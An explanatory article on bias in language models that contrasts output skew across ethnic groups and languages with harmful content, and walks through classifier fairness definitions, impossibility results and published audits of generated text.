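# Bias mitigation in text-generating AI: skew across language and ethnic groups versus harmful content

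## What bias meant for classifiers and what changes when a model writes text

Bias mitigation means changing a machine-learning system, or the data behind it, so that it stops disadvantaging some social groups. The term comes from research on classifiers, programs that sort people or texts into categories such as "likely to repay" or "spam". Developers and lawmakers now also use it for large language models, which write the text in chatbots. For these models, it can mean correcting unequal representation or service across ethnic groups and languages, or it can mean the different task of stopping hateful and illegal output.

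The same request can produce either skewed or harmful answers. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short profile of an invented doctor at a hospital in a city where a fifth of doctors are of South Asian descent. The developer collects a thousand answers to this request. They might all be courteous and well written but include no South Asian doctors. Or a fifth of them might describe South Asian doctors, but one of those profiles might contain a racist joke.

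The missing doctors are an example of output skew, which is the difference between how often groups, places or viewpoints appear in a large set of generated texts and how often they should appear according to a stated target. The target here is the workforce share, 20%. Someone could argue for the city's population shares or equal shares instead, which would change the measured skew without changing the texts. The racist joke is a harmful output, meaning a single text that is hateful, abusive or illegal in itself. A reader can recognize a harmful output from one answer but can't detect skew that way, and a filter for hateful language would pass all thousand polite profiles.

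Speakers of different languages or dialects may also get answers that differ in accuracy, usefulness or cost, which is a service gap. If the same request in Yoruba returns a garbled profile, the user gets a worse product regardless of who the doctor in the profile is.

### Three definitions of a fair classifier

When a program flags hateful comments on a website, a flag on a hateful comment is a true positive and a flag on a harmless one is a false positive. The true positive rate is the share of hateful comments the program flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless comments it flags. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are hateful.

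Most definitions of fairness for such programs are forms of group fairness. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form as |M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε, meaning that a statistic M, computed for each group G, may not differ between any two groups by more than a small tolerance ε. The definitions differ only in which statistic they use. Three choices matter here, where P(x | y) is the probability of x given y.

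Demographic parity requires the same rate of flags in each group, whatever the comments contain:

P(flag | group 1) = P(flag | group 2)

Equalized odds requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate:

P(flag | hateful, group 1) = P(flag | hateful, group 2)
P(flag | harmless, group 1) = P(flag | harmless, group 2)

Predictive parity requires the same precision, so that a flag is equally good evidence of hate in either group:

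P(hateful | flag, group 1) = P(hateful | flag, group 2)

Predictive parity is a simple form of calibration. Many classifiers give each comment a score, such as "70% likely to be hateful", and flag comments that score above a threshold. Calibration requires comments with the same score to be equally likely to be hateful in both groups. If the only outputs are flag and no flag, calibration implies predictive parity. But a classifier with calibrated graded scores can still violate predictive parity, because the two groups' scores may be distributed differently above the threshold.

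### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, two groups of users each post 1,000 comments on a website. Group 1 posts 200 hateful comments, and group 2 posts 100. A classifier flags 80% of the hateful comments and 10% of the harmless ones from each group.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hateful comments | 200 | 100 |
| True positives (80% of hateful) | 160 | 80 |
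| False positives (10% of harmless) | 80 | 90 |
| All flags | 240 | 170 |
| Share of comments with a flag | 24% | 17% |
| Precision | 67% | 47% |

The example satisfies equalized odds because it sets the error rates equal. It fails demographic parity because the classifier flags 24% of comments from group 1 and 17% from group 2. It also fails predictive parity, since two-thirds of the flagged comments from group 1 are hateful, but fewer than half of those from group 2 are.

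The developer might try to fix this while still catching 80% of the hate in each group. To raise precision for group 2 to 67%, the classifier can wrongly flag only 40 of that group's 900 harmless comments, a false positive rate of 4.4%. Harmless comments from group 1 are then more than twice as likely to be flagged as those from group 2, which violates equalized odds. The developer could instead aim for demographic parity by flagging 70 more harmless comments from group 2. Both groups then have a flag rate of 24%, but precision for group 2 drops to 33%.

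That last repair is perverse, and it illustrates an old complaint about demographic parity. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalized odds as an alternative and repeated two objections to demographic parity that Dwork and colleagues had already raised. First, a lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in another, as long as the acceptance rates matched. Second, the definition rules out a perfect predictor whenever the outcome it predicts is more common in one group than in another. On the invented website, a perfect classifier would flag exactly 200 and 100 comments, which would violate demographic parity but satisfy the other two definitions.

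Hardt and colleagues also dismissed the idea of simply hiding group membership from the program, because other features reveal it. In comments, for example, spelling and vocabulary often indicate a writer's dialect.

### Why the definitions conflict

A better engineer could not have rescued the example without making the classifier perfect. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that four quantities are always tied together:

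false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group's comments that are hateful. For group 1, the right-hand side is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 10%. If group 2 has the same precision and true positive rate, only the first factor changes, from 0.25 to 0.11, so the false positive rate must be 4.4%. When base rates differ, an imperfect classifier with equal precision for both groups must therefore have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both.

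Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Both were right about the numbers. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. When base rates are that far apart, a tool that satisfies predictive parity cannot also have equal error rates.

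Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for graded scores. They required calibration within each group, in the strict sense that 70% of the cases scored 0.7 turn out positive. They also required balance, meaning that cases that turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, as do cases that turn out negative. These conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates.

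A little algebra shows why. With calibrated scores, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Balance requires harmless comments to have the same average score, x, in both groups, and hateful comments to have the same average score, y. Then p = (1 − p)x + py. If x is 0 and y is 1, prediction is perfect and the equation holds for any p. For any other x and y, exactly one value of p solves the equation, so both groups must have the same base rate. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can nearly hold only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result applies to human judges as well as software.

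The choice between these definitions depends on what harm a mistake does and to whom, which is why Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. If every flag brings a week's suspension, unequal false positive rates mean that blameless people in one group are suspended more often than those in the other. If a flag only sends the comment to a human moderator, unequal precision may matter more, because moderators could learn to distrust flags on one group. All of these calculations also depend on correct labels. When the people who labelled the comments misread a dialect as abuse, the base rates are wrong, and a classifier can have equal measured error rates while treating one group worse.

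### How a language model produces text

Unlike a classifier, a language model builds its output one word at a time. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word (strictly, the next token, which is a word or piece of a word) from the words before it. Given "So long and thanks for", the model in the book's example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and smaller amounts to other words. The software picks one of these at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The finished answer is one random draw from a probability distribution over possible texts, so sending the same request again can produce a different answer.

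This makes output skew a statistical question. If a chatbot exactly matches the 20% target for South Asian doctors, ten answers in a row will still include none of them about 11% of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times), so ten such answers are weak evidence of skew. A hundred in a row without one would be next to impossible. A single harmful output, however, is enough to show that the model can produce it, although a developer may need to sample a great many answers to find one that occurs once in 100,000.

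The same model can also classify text. In another chapter, Jurafsky and Martin use a model to classify the sentiment of "I like Jackie Chan" by comparing the probabilities it gives to "positive" and "negative" as the next word. The definitions above apply directly to that use, but much less obviously to a story or a profile, which has no correct answer to count errors against.

Developers can pursue either aim at any of several points between the raw data and the text a user reads.

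The earliest is the training data. In pretraining, the main training run, the model learns to predict the next token across billions of words, mostly from the web. Jurafsky and Martin note that authors from the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of this text, which pulls the output towards their topics and perspectives. To address skew, developers can add text by or about other groups. They can also try to limit harmful output by deleting pages with the help of a toxicity classifier, a model that scores text for rudeness, abuse or hate. The moderation program from the worked example is now being used to build another model, so its false positives remove harmless pages from the training data.

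Later training includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from sample requests paired with good responses. Some of these responses are refusals, for instance to help someone get another person's social security number. Later training also includes preference alignment, in which people or other models compare two candidate answers, and training then makes the chosen kind more probable and the rejected kind less so. Safety training, which teaches a model to decline or redirect harmful requests, uses both methods, but they can serve other goals too. A developer could reward answers that vary the ethnicity of invented doctors, although a judge who sees only two profiles at a time can't tell whether the mix of ethnicities across a thousand profiles matches a target.

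Developers can also leave the trained model alone and change how it runs. They usually place a system prompt, a standing instruction that the user does not see, ahead of every conversation, and it can ask for variety or forbid slurs. They also choose how to sample. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture slides give the standard formula for temperature, a setting T that controls how adventurous the sampling is:

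P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T)

Here s(w) is the raw score that the network gives to word w, and the sum runs over every possible next word w′. Lower temperatures favour words that are already likely. Suppose a doctor's background depends on a single word, and that at T = 1 the model describes a South Asian doctor 20% of the time. At T = 0.5 the share falls to about 6%. With greedy decoding, where the software always takes the most probable word, it falls to zero. Neither change alters the training data or makes the texts ruder.

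Finally, a developer can check the finished text, using a toxicity classifier to block harmful answers or a second program to rewrite them. This suits harmful content, which can be detected in a single answer. A filter that checks answers one at a time cannot detect skew, because skew only shows up when many answers are compared.

### Representational and allocative harm

Researchers also classify bias by the harm it causes. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) uses a distinction that goes back to Kate Crawford and others in 2017. Allocative harm (often called "allocational") arises when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs. Representational harm arises when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it, or fails to recognise that it exists.

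Research on classifiers focused largely on allocative harm, since a loan decision or a risk score directly determines what somebody gets. Generated text can also affect what people get, but less directly. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which ChatGPT wrote letters of recommendation for invented people. It called Kelly "warm and amiable" and Joseph a "natural leader and role model". The portrayal is itself a representational harm, and it could lead to an allocative one if an employer read such letters and hired Joseph.

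The distinction doesn't match the two meanings of bias mitigation. The thousand profiles without a South Asian doctor and the one profile with the racist joke both cause representational harm. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) follows Crawford in listing under-representation and denigration as separate types of this harm. Gallegos and colleagues likewise list erasure and misrepresentation separately from derogatory language and toxicity.

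The service gap is harder to classify. Gallegos and colleagues count worse performance for some groups or dialects as representational, whereas *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) puts it in a separate category, "capability fairness". A model meets that standard when it performs equally well across groups or when any difference is justified. The gap can also reasonably be called allocative, at least where people depend on the model for something they need.

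Finer labels would matter less if researchers routinely said which problem they were working on. Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that the papers often didn't specify this. Thirty gave allocative harm as a motivation, but only four offered a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on stereotyping were clear enough to get their own category in the survey, which grouped unequal performance, text that misrepresents a group's share of the population, and denigrating language together because most of the papers on them were too vague to sort further.

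## Applying classifier fairness definitions to generated text

To check a classifier for demographic parity, an auditor needs to know what the program decided in each case and which group the person belongs to. Equalized odds and predictive parity also require the correct answer in each case. For example, counting a comment filter's false positives requires knowing which comments were harmless. An auditor can get all of this information for a comment filter, but little of it for the thousand invented doctors.

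| | Decision | Group label | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Equalized odds | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Predictive parity | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| What a doctor profile offers | None | Only if the text reveals it | None |

When a chatbot invents a doctor, no one is hired or rejected, so there is no decision for classifier fairness definitions to compare. There is also no correct answer to check the output against. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Should Be Generated?* that an invented character has no true ethnicity, so no single profile can be wrong about it.

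The group label is often missing in practice too. Zheng and colleagues collected 51,840 texts from six current models, each about a character with a given role in a given place. They labelled a character's race, religion or sexual orientation only where the text stated it, and did not guess from names. When the prompt left demographic attributes open, they could compare all six models only on gender. To study the other attributes, they had to tell the models to mention them, and they found in a check that this instruction could itself change the mix of characters. They therefore report the share of texts that reveal an attribute separately from the mix of groups within those texts. Otherwise, a model that mentions ethnicity in one profile out of twenty could look identical to one that always mentions it.

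Researchers have mostly worked around these gaps by scoring the texts, by changing which group the prompt mentions, or by treating the details the model invents as its decision.

### Scoring the text

A second program can score each text, for example on how positive, toxic or long it is. The general form of group fairness then applies directly, with the average score as the statistic. Doan and colleagues describe an early comparison in which researchers had GPT-3, a 2020 model, complete the phrase "People would describe the Asian person as" and the same phrase about a Black person. GPT-3 consistently produced more favourable words for the Asian person. The score can also come from the model's own probabilities. *Fair-GPTQ* (2025) compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotypical ending of a sentence and to the opposite ending.

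A score leaves out much of a text's content. For example, ChatGPT's letters for Kelly and Joseph would both score high for positive sentiment, despite the stereotypes in them. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) argues more generally that group fairness relies on statistics for numerical outputs, which are poorly suited to long answers. If the scoring program misjudges texts about one group, its errors also distort the comparison between groups.

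*Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) compares generated biographies with Wikipedia biographies separately for each gender, which it labels by counting pronouns. It measures how many of the generated texts resemble real ones and how much of the real texts' variety the model reproduces. The real texts give the auditor something close to a correct answer. But a model could do equally well on both measures for both genders and still write 95 biographies of men for every five of women.

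### Swapping the group in the prompt

Another test needs neither a correct answer nor a target distribution. The auditor changes the group named in a prompt and looks at whether the answer changes. The idea comes from counterfactual fairness, a definition that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017: a prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) writes it as

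P(Ŷ_a = o | Z = z, A = a) = P(Ŷ_a′ = o | Z = z, A = a)

Here A is the person's group, Z is everything else the program observes, o is any possible outcome, and Ŷ_a is the prediction the program would have made if the group had been a. For language models, the paper replaces the person with two prompts built from one template, differing only in the words that express the group. The model must behave the same way on both. The paper also proposes training objectives to enforce this, since standard reward-based training does not.

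*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) used such pairs to audit how language models rank emergency patients by urgency. The second description in each pair changed the patient's gender and gave a matching first name, but kept the same complaint, vital signs and medical history. The researchers made no second version for 22 patients with conditions linked to sex, such as pregnancy or prostate complaints, because the swap wouldn't have made sense.

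*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an approach in which a failed comparison can count as a "fairness bug", much like a bug in ordinary software. This label may be premature, because a model can change its answer for reasons unrelated to the group.

Swapping the group mentioned in a prompt also changes the wording, so a changed answer may be a reaction to the wording rather than evidence of bias. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested the model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 exam-style patient cases. Its answer changed in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the patient's gender, and in 14.1% when they kept the gender and had a program reword one sentence. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

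Yang and colleagues propose comparing each swap with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the tokens. The shares need to match because larger paraphrases can change more answers. On one medical question, the rate of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrased share of the text grew from 5% to 60%. They then reanalysed a dataset of 100 patient cases on which an earlier study had reported that models were sensitive to gender and writing style. Of 120 tests, five were significant after correction for the number of tests. All five involved more colourful language, and none involved gender.

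DiscrimEval is a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions about people who differ only in age, gender or race. In a rerun, describing the person as Black multiplied the odds of a "yes" by about 2.7 on one Llama model. However, none of the 14 group comparisons was statistically distinguishable from the effect of a paraphrase.

This does not show that the models are unbiased, because the rate of changed answers ignores direction. If rewording flips answers at random while a gender swap always flips them against women, the two rates can match even though the model is biased. So Yang and colleagues also tested direction, using real biographies of professors and nurses. Changing a biography to female cut the odds that the model Qwen3-32B assigned to "professor" by about 40%. The final answer rarely changed, because the model usually favored one occupation strongly. The swap flipped only 0.7 percentage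 points more answers than a paraphrase did, so a test that counted only flips would have made the model look nearly unbiased.

Yang and colleagues note that a paraphrase can alter the meaning slightly, which sets the threshold for detecting bias too high, and that their medical datasets were small. Their most sensitive measures also require the probabilities of fixed answer options, which an open-ended story doesn't have.

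Stories and other long answers also vary by chance, so *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* compares whole sets of answers for each group by similarity in meaning, rather than comparing single answers. *Belief-Sim* (2026) cautions that a changed answer need not come from a stereotype, and that a low rate of changes does not guarantee fairness, because a model can infer group membership from other details.

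### Treating the invented attribute as the decision

Sterlie, Weng and Feragen (2024), in *Generalizing Fairness to Generative Language Models via Reformulation of Non-discrimination Criteria*, took the definitions for classifiers and restated them for generated text. They use the textbook names independence, separation and sufficiency, which correspond roughly to demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Let A be gender, C a category into which an auditor can sort each answer, and Y the correct answer, if there is one:

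Independence: C ⊥ A
Separation: C ⊥ A | Y
Sufficiency: Y ⊥ A | C

The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar means "among cases with the same value of".

To test independence, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4, a 2023 model, for 30-word anecdotes about people in named professions. They collected 3,000 and read each character's gender from names and pronouns. They then calculated normalized mutual information, which measures how much the profession reveals about the gender:

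NMI = (H(A) + H(C) − H(A, C)) / √(H(A) × H(C))

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The result is 0 if profession and gender are unrelated and 1 if each fully determines the other. GPT-4 scored 0.426, and 94% of its anecdotes matched the prevailing stereotype. Women make up 51% of cafeteria attendants in US labour statistics but 100% in the anecdotes. They make up 39% of mathematicians in the statistics, yet 93% of GPT-4's mathematicians were men.

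In this test, the prompt specifies the profession and the model generates the gender, whereas a classifier takes in a person's details and assigns an outcome. Reversing the direction doesn't affect the math because independence is symmetric. But a score of 0 requires the same share of women among firefighters as among librarians, so a model that matched the real workforce exactly would fail. Using this definition therefore means adopting a target distribution, which still has to be justified.

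The result is also specific to its time. In 2026, Zheng and colleagues asked six models to invent a chief executive in the United States 30 times each, and between 77% and 100% of each model's characters were women.

Separation and sufficiency require a correct answer. Anecdotes don't have one, so Sterlie and colleagues switched to questions that do. In their first experiment, a nurse and a doctor give different answers to a medical exam question. The prompt states that only one answer is correct and that "she" (or "he") is right, then asks who is right. GPT-4 should decide based only on the medical content.

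| | "She" is right | "He" is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse is correct, GPT-4 picks the doctor | 28% | 59% |
| Doctor is correct, GPT-4 picks the nurse | 18% | 0% |
| Precision when GPT-4 picks the nurse | 80% | 100% |

GPT-4 had such a strong bias against treating nurses as male that it got most questions about male nurses wrong. Its error rates fail separation by a wide margin. The violation of sufficiency looks milder, since precision of 80% against 100% would just pass a common rule of thumb that allows differences of up to 20%. Sterlie and colleagues conclude that auditors should check both separation and sufficiency.

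GPT-4 sometimes gets medical questions wrong regardless of bias, so the second experiment used questions that require only common knowledge. One prompt states that a doctor and a hospital nurse work together and that "she" performs an operation, then asks who performs it. Without pronouns, GPT-4 answered all six such questions correctly every time. When the pronoun went against the stereotype, it got five of the six wrong in all 50 repetitions, failing to identify women as surgeons, dentists or pilots and men as nurses or flight attendants.

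It is hard to explain that as anything but stereotyping. But the test used only six sentences, repeated 50 times, and Sterlie and colleagues acknowledge that a different template might give a different result, or that a developer could train a model to pass these ones. Sorting answers into categories also discards their tone. The larger limitation is that separation and sufficiency worked here because the questions had two possible answers, one of them correct, which made the language model a classifier again. Only independence applied to text GPT-4 wrote freely.

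### The case against a generally fair model

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that such repairs cannot make a general-purpose model fair, however good the measurements become. Their argument rests on four premises, some stronger than others.

One argument is that nobody can remove sensitive attributes from text the way a lender can delete the gender column from a spreadsheet. Take a sentence saying that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" breaks the sentence, and replacing it with "a country" hides the clue that she visited Brazil. Language models can also guess a writer's age, location and gender from Reddit posts. This argument seems right, but it rules out only a weak form of fairness, one that Hardt and colleagues had already rejected for ordinary classifiers.

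The next premise concerns fairness to the people who produce content. In search engines, this often means giving websites or businesses an equitable share of exposure. That measure still works when a user asks a chatbot for coffee shops in San Francisco, since the user will presumably visit one. If the user asks how to roast coffee beans, however, the chatbot can answer from what others wrote without sending anyone to their websites. Equal exposure then means little, because every site may get none. The failure of this one measure doesn't show that fairness to producers is impossible, and Anthis and colleagues suggest counting the chatbot's developer as another party, one that takes value from the producers. The premise also has little bearing on how a model portrays or serves ethnic groups.

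The argument depends mostly on the third premise, that fairness in one context does not carry over to others. A bank may want a model to ignore gender in a loan decision, but the same model may need gender to give medical advice or to edit an email about a conflict at work, so removing the information for the first task makes the model worse at the others. Populations also differ, and Anthis and colleagues cite a proof by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can be fair on every population it might be used on. Each combination of task, population and attribute may need its own test, and there are far too many to test them all.

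This is a good argument against certifying a model as fair in general, but a weaker one against the possibility that one model could behave fairly in many settings. A language model reads the prompt, so it could in principle use gender in a medical question and ignore it in a loan application. Anthis and colleagues say that current methods cannot adjust a model this precisely, which leaves open whether future methods could.

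Finally, combining fair models does not guarantee a fair system, a result Anthis and colleagues credit to Dwork and Ilvento. Suppose two screening programs each pass half of the applicants from each of two groups, so that each satisfies demographic parity. In group 1, both programs pass the same half, so 50% of applicants get through both. In group 2, they pass opposite halves, so nobody gets through both. Chatbots often combine several models, so they can have this problem too, but the combined system may still be fair, and an auditor can test it. Anthis and colleagues also hope that one model could check another for fairness in a particular setting, though they warn that the checker might reinforce its own blind spots.

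Their conclusion is milder than their title. They acknowledge that they did not develop the argument mathematically and that it might not apply to a new framework. They also recommend that fairness evaluation continue, in specific contexts and against specific harms, and that developers share data on how people actually use their models. They distrust the "trick test", and their example is the kind of pronoun puzzle that Sterlie and colleagues used.

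### Passing a bias test and discriminating anyway

Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, built a hiring system that shows why the context matters. They generated 250 résumés for a social worker's job and made four copies of each, identical except for a name and email address typical of white, Black, Asian or Hispanic applicants. Five small language models summarized the résumés. Another model, acting as the hiring manager, used only the summaries to decide whom to interview.

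Each model's average score on ROUGE, a standard measure of how much of a reference summary's wording a new summary reproduces, varied by no more than 0.02 between groups, too little to suggest much of a problem. Llama-2-7B scored highest overall, so a company might well have chosen it. But with Llama-2-7B's summaries, the simulated manager picked white applicants at a rate about 5% higher than Black or Hispanic applicants with the same résumés. With Gemma-2-2B, which had a slightly lower ROUGE score, the largest gap was under 2%.

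A pair of summaries from a third model shows how the test missed this. The summary for "Diego Hernandez" had a better ROUGE score than the one for "John Harris", 0.42 against 0.33, but it was about a quarter shorter and less positive in tone, and only Harris got an interview. Length, tone and words suggesting emotional intelligence or reliability tracked the interview gap better than ROUGE did.

When Zollo and colleagues hid the names from Llama-2-7B and showed them only to the simulated manager, the decisions became significantly less biased, so the summaries were the main source of the gap. This result also qualifies the first premise of Anthis and colleagues. A developer cannot remove gender or ethnicity from a training corpus, but can sometimes hide the most obvious signal in a single task.

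The manager was a language model, and Zollo and colleagues don't claim that a human would have made the same choices. The experiment does show that decisions can be unequal even when scores on a generic quality measure are equal. The evidence for their suggested replacement measures is weaker, because it comes from one job and a handful of models.

Their other experiments show how easily a developer can rank models wrongly. Two of them tested for harmful output about a group through red teaming, which means attacking a model with prompts designed to provoke bad answers. They had seven language models write 1,000 hostile question templates each, then used these to ask four chatbots questions about women. Llama3-8B was the most easily provoked across all the attackers, but it looked like the safest of the four when Mistral-7B was the only attacker.

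Conversation length also affected which model looked less biased. In questions about homosexual people, Gemma-2-9B looked less biased than Gemma-2-2B when the hostile question came first, but more biased when ordinary exchanges about mathematics or health came before it.

The last experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. Users can adjust its "guidance scale", which controls how closely its output follows known images. At a low setting, a classifier for sexual content gave similar scores to pictures of white, Black, Asian and Latina women. At higher settings, the scores for Latina women rose steeply while the others barely changed. A developer who tested only the low setting would have found little difference between the groups.

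### When groups should get different answers

All these tests treat a difference between groups as a sign of unfairness. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that this is sometimes the wrong standard. In the United States, a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. A clothing store that bans headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap but generally has to accommodate a hijab. A model that gave the same answer for both groups in these cases would pass a swap test but be wrong about the law.

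Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded identical treatment. They built eight of their own, each with 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer singles out a group in half of the questions and treats the groups alike in the rest. Four of the benchmarks are descriptive, with questions about facts such as law, religious demographics or who is overrepresented in an occupation. The other four are normative and depend on values. One of these includes the question of whether it is more harmful to assume that a man in a wheelchair failed to understand a discussion or to assume the same of a man with a new briefcase.

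They score models on two measures:

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)
CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

In the questions where the groups differ, A is the number of answers that pick the correct group, B the number that pick the wrong group and C the number that see no difference. D and E count the answers that pick one group or the other in questions where the groups should be treated alike. Suppose a model picks the correct group in 600 of 1,000 questions where the groups differ, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of 1,000 questions where they should be treated alike. Its DiffAware is 0.6 and its CtxtAware is 600/800, or 0.75. A model that always answers "no difference" gets a DiffAware of 0, and one that guesses at random gets a third on both measures.

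In tests of ten models in late 2024, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o looked almost perfectly fair on two popular older benchmarks, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new benchmarks.

More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores, which is modest evidence that a single model can adapt its treatment of groups to the context. They did not have higher DiffAware scores, which Wang and colleagues suspect depend more on later training, when developers shape how a model answers.

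Wang and colleagues gave three of the larger models four published debiasing prompts, which tell a model to avoid stereotypes or ignore protected characteristics. The prompts lowered DiffAware scores in nearly every case. With such a prompt, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither women nor men were.

The drop was much larger on the normative benchmarks, but those are the easiest to dispute. One has questions about whether particular groups deserve extra efforts to increase their numbers in an occupation, and someone who opposes affirmative action would reject its answer key. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the benchmarks that fit their own values and purpose. The factual questions give firmer evidence, because the debiasing prompts led models to give false answers in place of true ones. But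 all the questions are multiple choice, and half of the benchmarks are explicitly about the United States, so the scores may not predict how a model writes a story or a reference letter.

Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences could raise DiffAware, but they lowered CtxtAware because the models also began to distinguish between groups in questions where they should have treated them alike.

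## Skew across ethnic groups and languages

How a model should treat a group and how often the group should appear in its stories both depend on the question. Any measurement of output skew therefore depends on the target distribution, meaning the shares that the texts are supposed to match.

A service gap between languages or dialects is a separate problem from unbalanced representation. A chatbot could write English stories with a balanced cast but give garbled answers in Yoruba, or it could answer equally well in every language but give every engineer in its stories the same English name, such as John.

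Differences in how well a model performs across languages are easier to measure than skew in how often ethnic groups appear in its stories. An arithmetic problem has the same answer in Hindi as in English, so an auditor can compare accuracy across languages. For stories, the auditor has to count the characters from each ethnic group and choose a target share for each.

### Counting against a target

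Suppose a model writes 1,000 stories about engineers, and 30 of the engineers have names from one ethnic group. That group makes up 12% of the country's population and 6% of its working engineers, and the country has four ethnic groups.

| Target distribution | Group's target share | Share in the stories | Ratio to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 12% | 3% | 0.25 |
| Engineering workforce | 6% | 3% | 0.5 |
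| Equal shares for four groups | 25% | 3% | 0.12 |

The stories include too few of these engineers to meet any of the three targets. Doubling the number to 60 would meet the workforce target but go only halfway to the population target.

Each target has a reasonable defence. Workforce shares make the stories realistic, but if discrimination keeps the group out of engineering, the stories will reproduce the effects of that discrimination. Population shares represent the group in proportion to its size, but make the stories somewhat less realistic. Equal shares make small groups visible, but they depend on how the auditor defines the groups. If a census form divides the same population into seven groups instead of four, the target falls from 25% to 14% and the ratio rises from 0.12 to 0.21, even though the stories haven't changed.

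The auditor couldn't detect any of this from a handful of stories. With 1,000 stories, a true share of 3% would rarely be measured as less than 2% or more than 4%, so the auditor can be confident that the model falls short of 6%.

### How a majority becomes everyone

Skewed training data can produce skewed stories, and the way the software picks words can make the skew worse. Suppose 60% of the engineers in the data come from a majority group and 40% from a minority, and the model has learned those probabilities exactly. If the software picks at random according to those probabilities, about 600 of every 1,000 engineers it writes about will come from the majority. If it always picks the most likely option, all 1,000 will.

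Low temperatures have an intermediate effect, raising the majority's share to 69% at T = 0.5 and 84% at T = 0.25.

Real models generate names rather than groups, which can change which group benefits. If the majority's 60% probability is split equally among 30 names and the minority's 40% among ten, each majority name has a probability of 2% and each minority name 4%. The most likely names then all belong to the minority. Sampling that favours the most likely names therefore benefits groups with a few very common names.

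### Half a million stories

In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) counted the fictional characters in 500,000 short stories about Americans at school, at work and in personal relationships. Five models (ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2) wrote the stories between August and November 2023. None of the prompts mentioned race.

Each of the 50 scenarios had two versions. In one, the characters had equal power, such as two romantic partners on a date. In the other, one character had more power, such as a star student mentoring a struggling one.

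Most characters had only a first name, so the researchers estimated race from that. They used Florida voter records, in which 27 million people had reported their own race, and split each character among groups in proportion to the races of voters with that name. A character named Sarah, for example, counts as 75% white. The voter records don't separate out Middle Eastern and Pacific Islander names, so for those the researchers used the names of people on Wikipedia. They then divided each group's share of characters by its share of the US population to get the ratio to target, as in the engineer example.

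In the stories about equals, between 71% and 84% of characters were white, depending on the model and the setting. No other group exceeded 13.2%. In workplace stories, the median ratio across models was 1.34 for white characters, 0.66 for Pacific Islanders and 0.22 for Middle Eastern or North African characters. A few names dominated, with Sarah appearing 11,699 times in the 75,000 school stories about equals.

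The pattern changed when one character needed help. These are the counts for four names in the school stories:

| Name | Stories about equals | As star student | As struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |

An auditor who pooled all the stories would find many more Latina characters than one who looked only at stories about equals, because so many of the struggling characters are named Maria. A developer could even reach a population target by adding more of these struggling characters. An audit therefore has to count characters by role as well as by group. The struggling characters were also often foreigners. In one Claude 2.0 story, Maria has just moved from Mexico and needs John's help in Spanish class, although Spanish is her native language.

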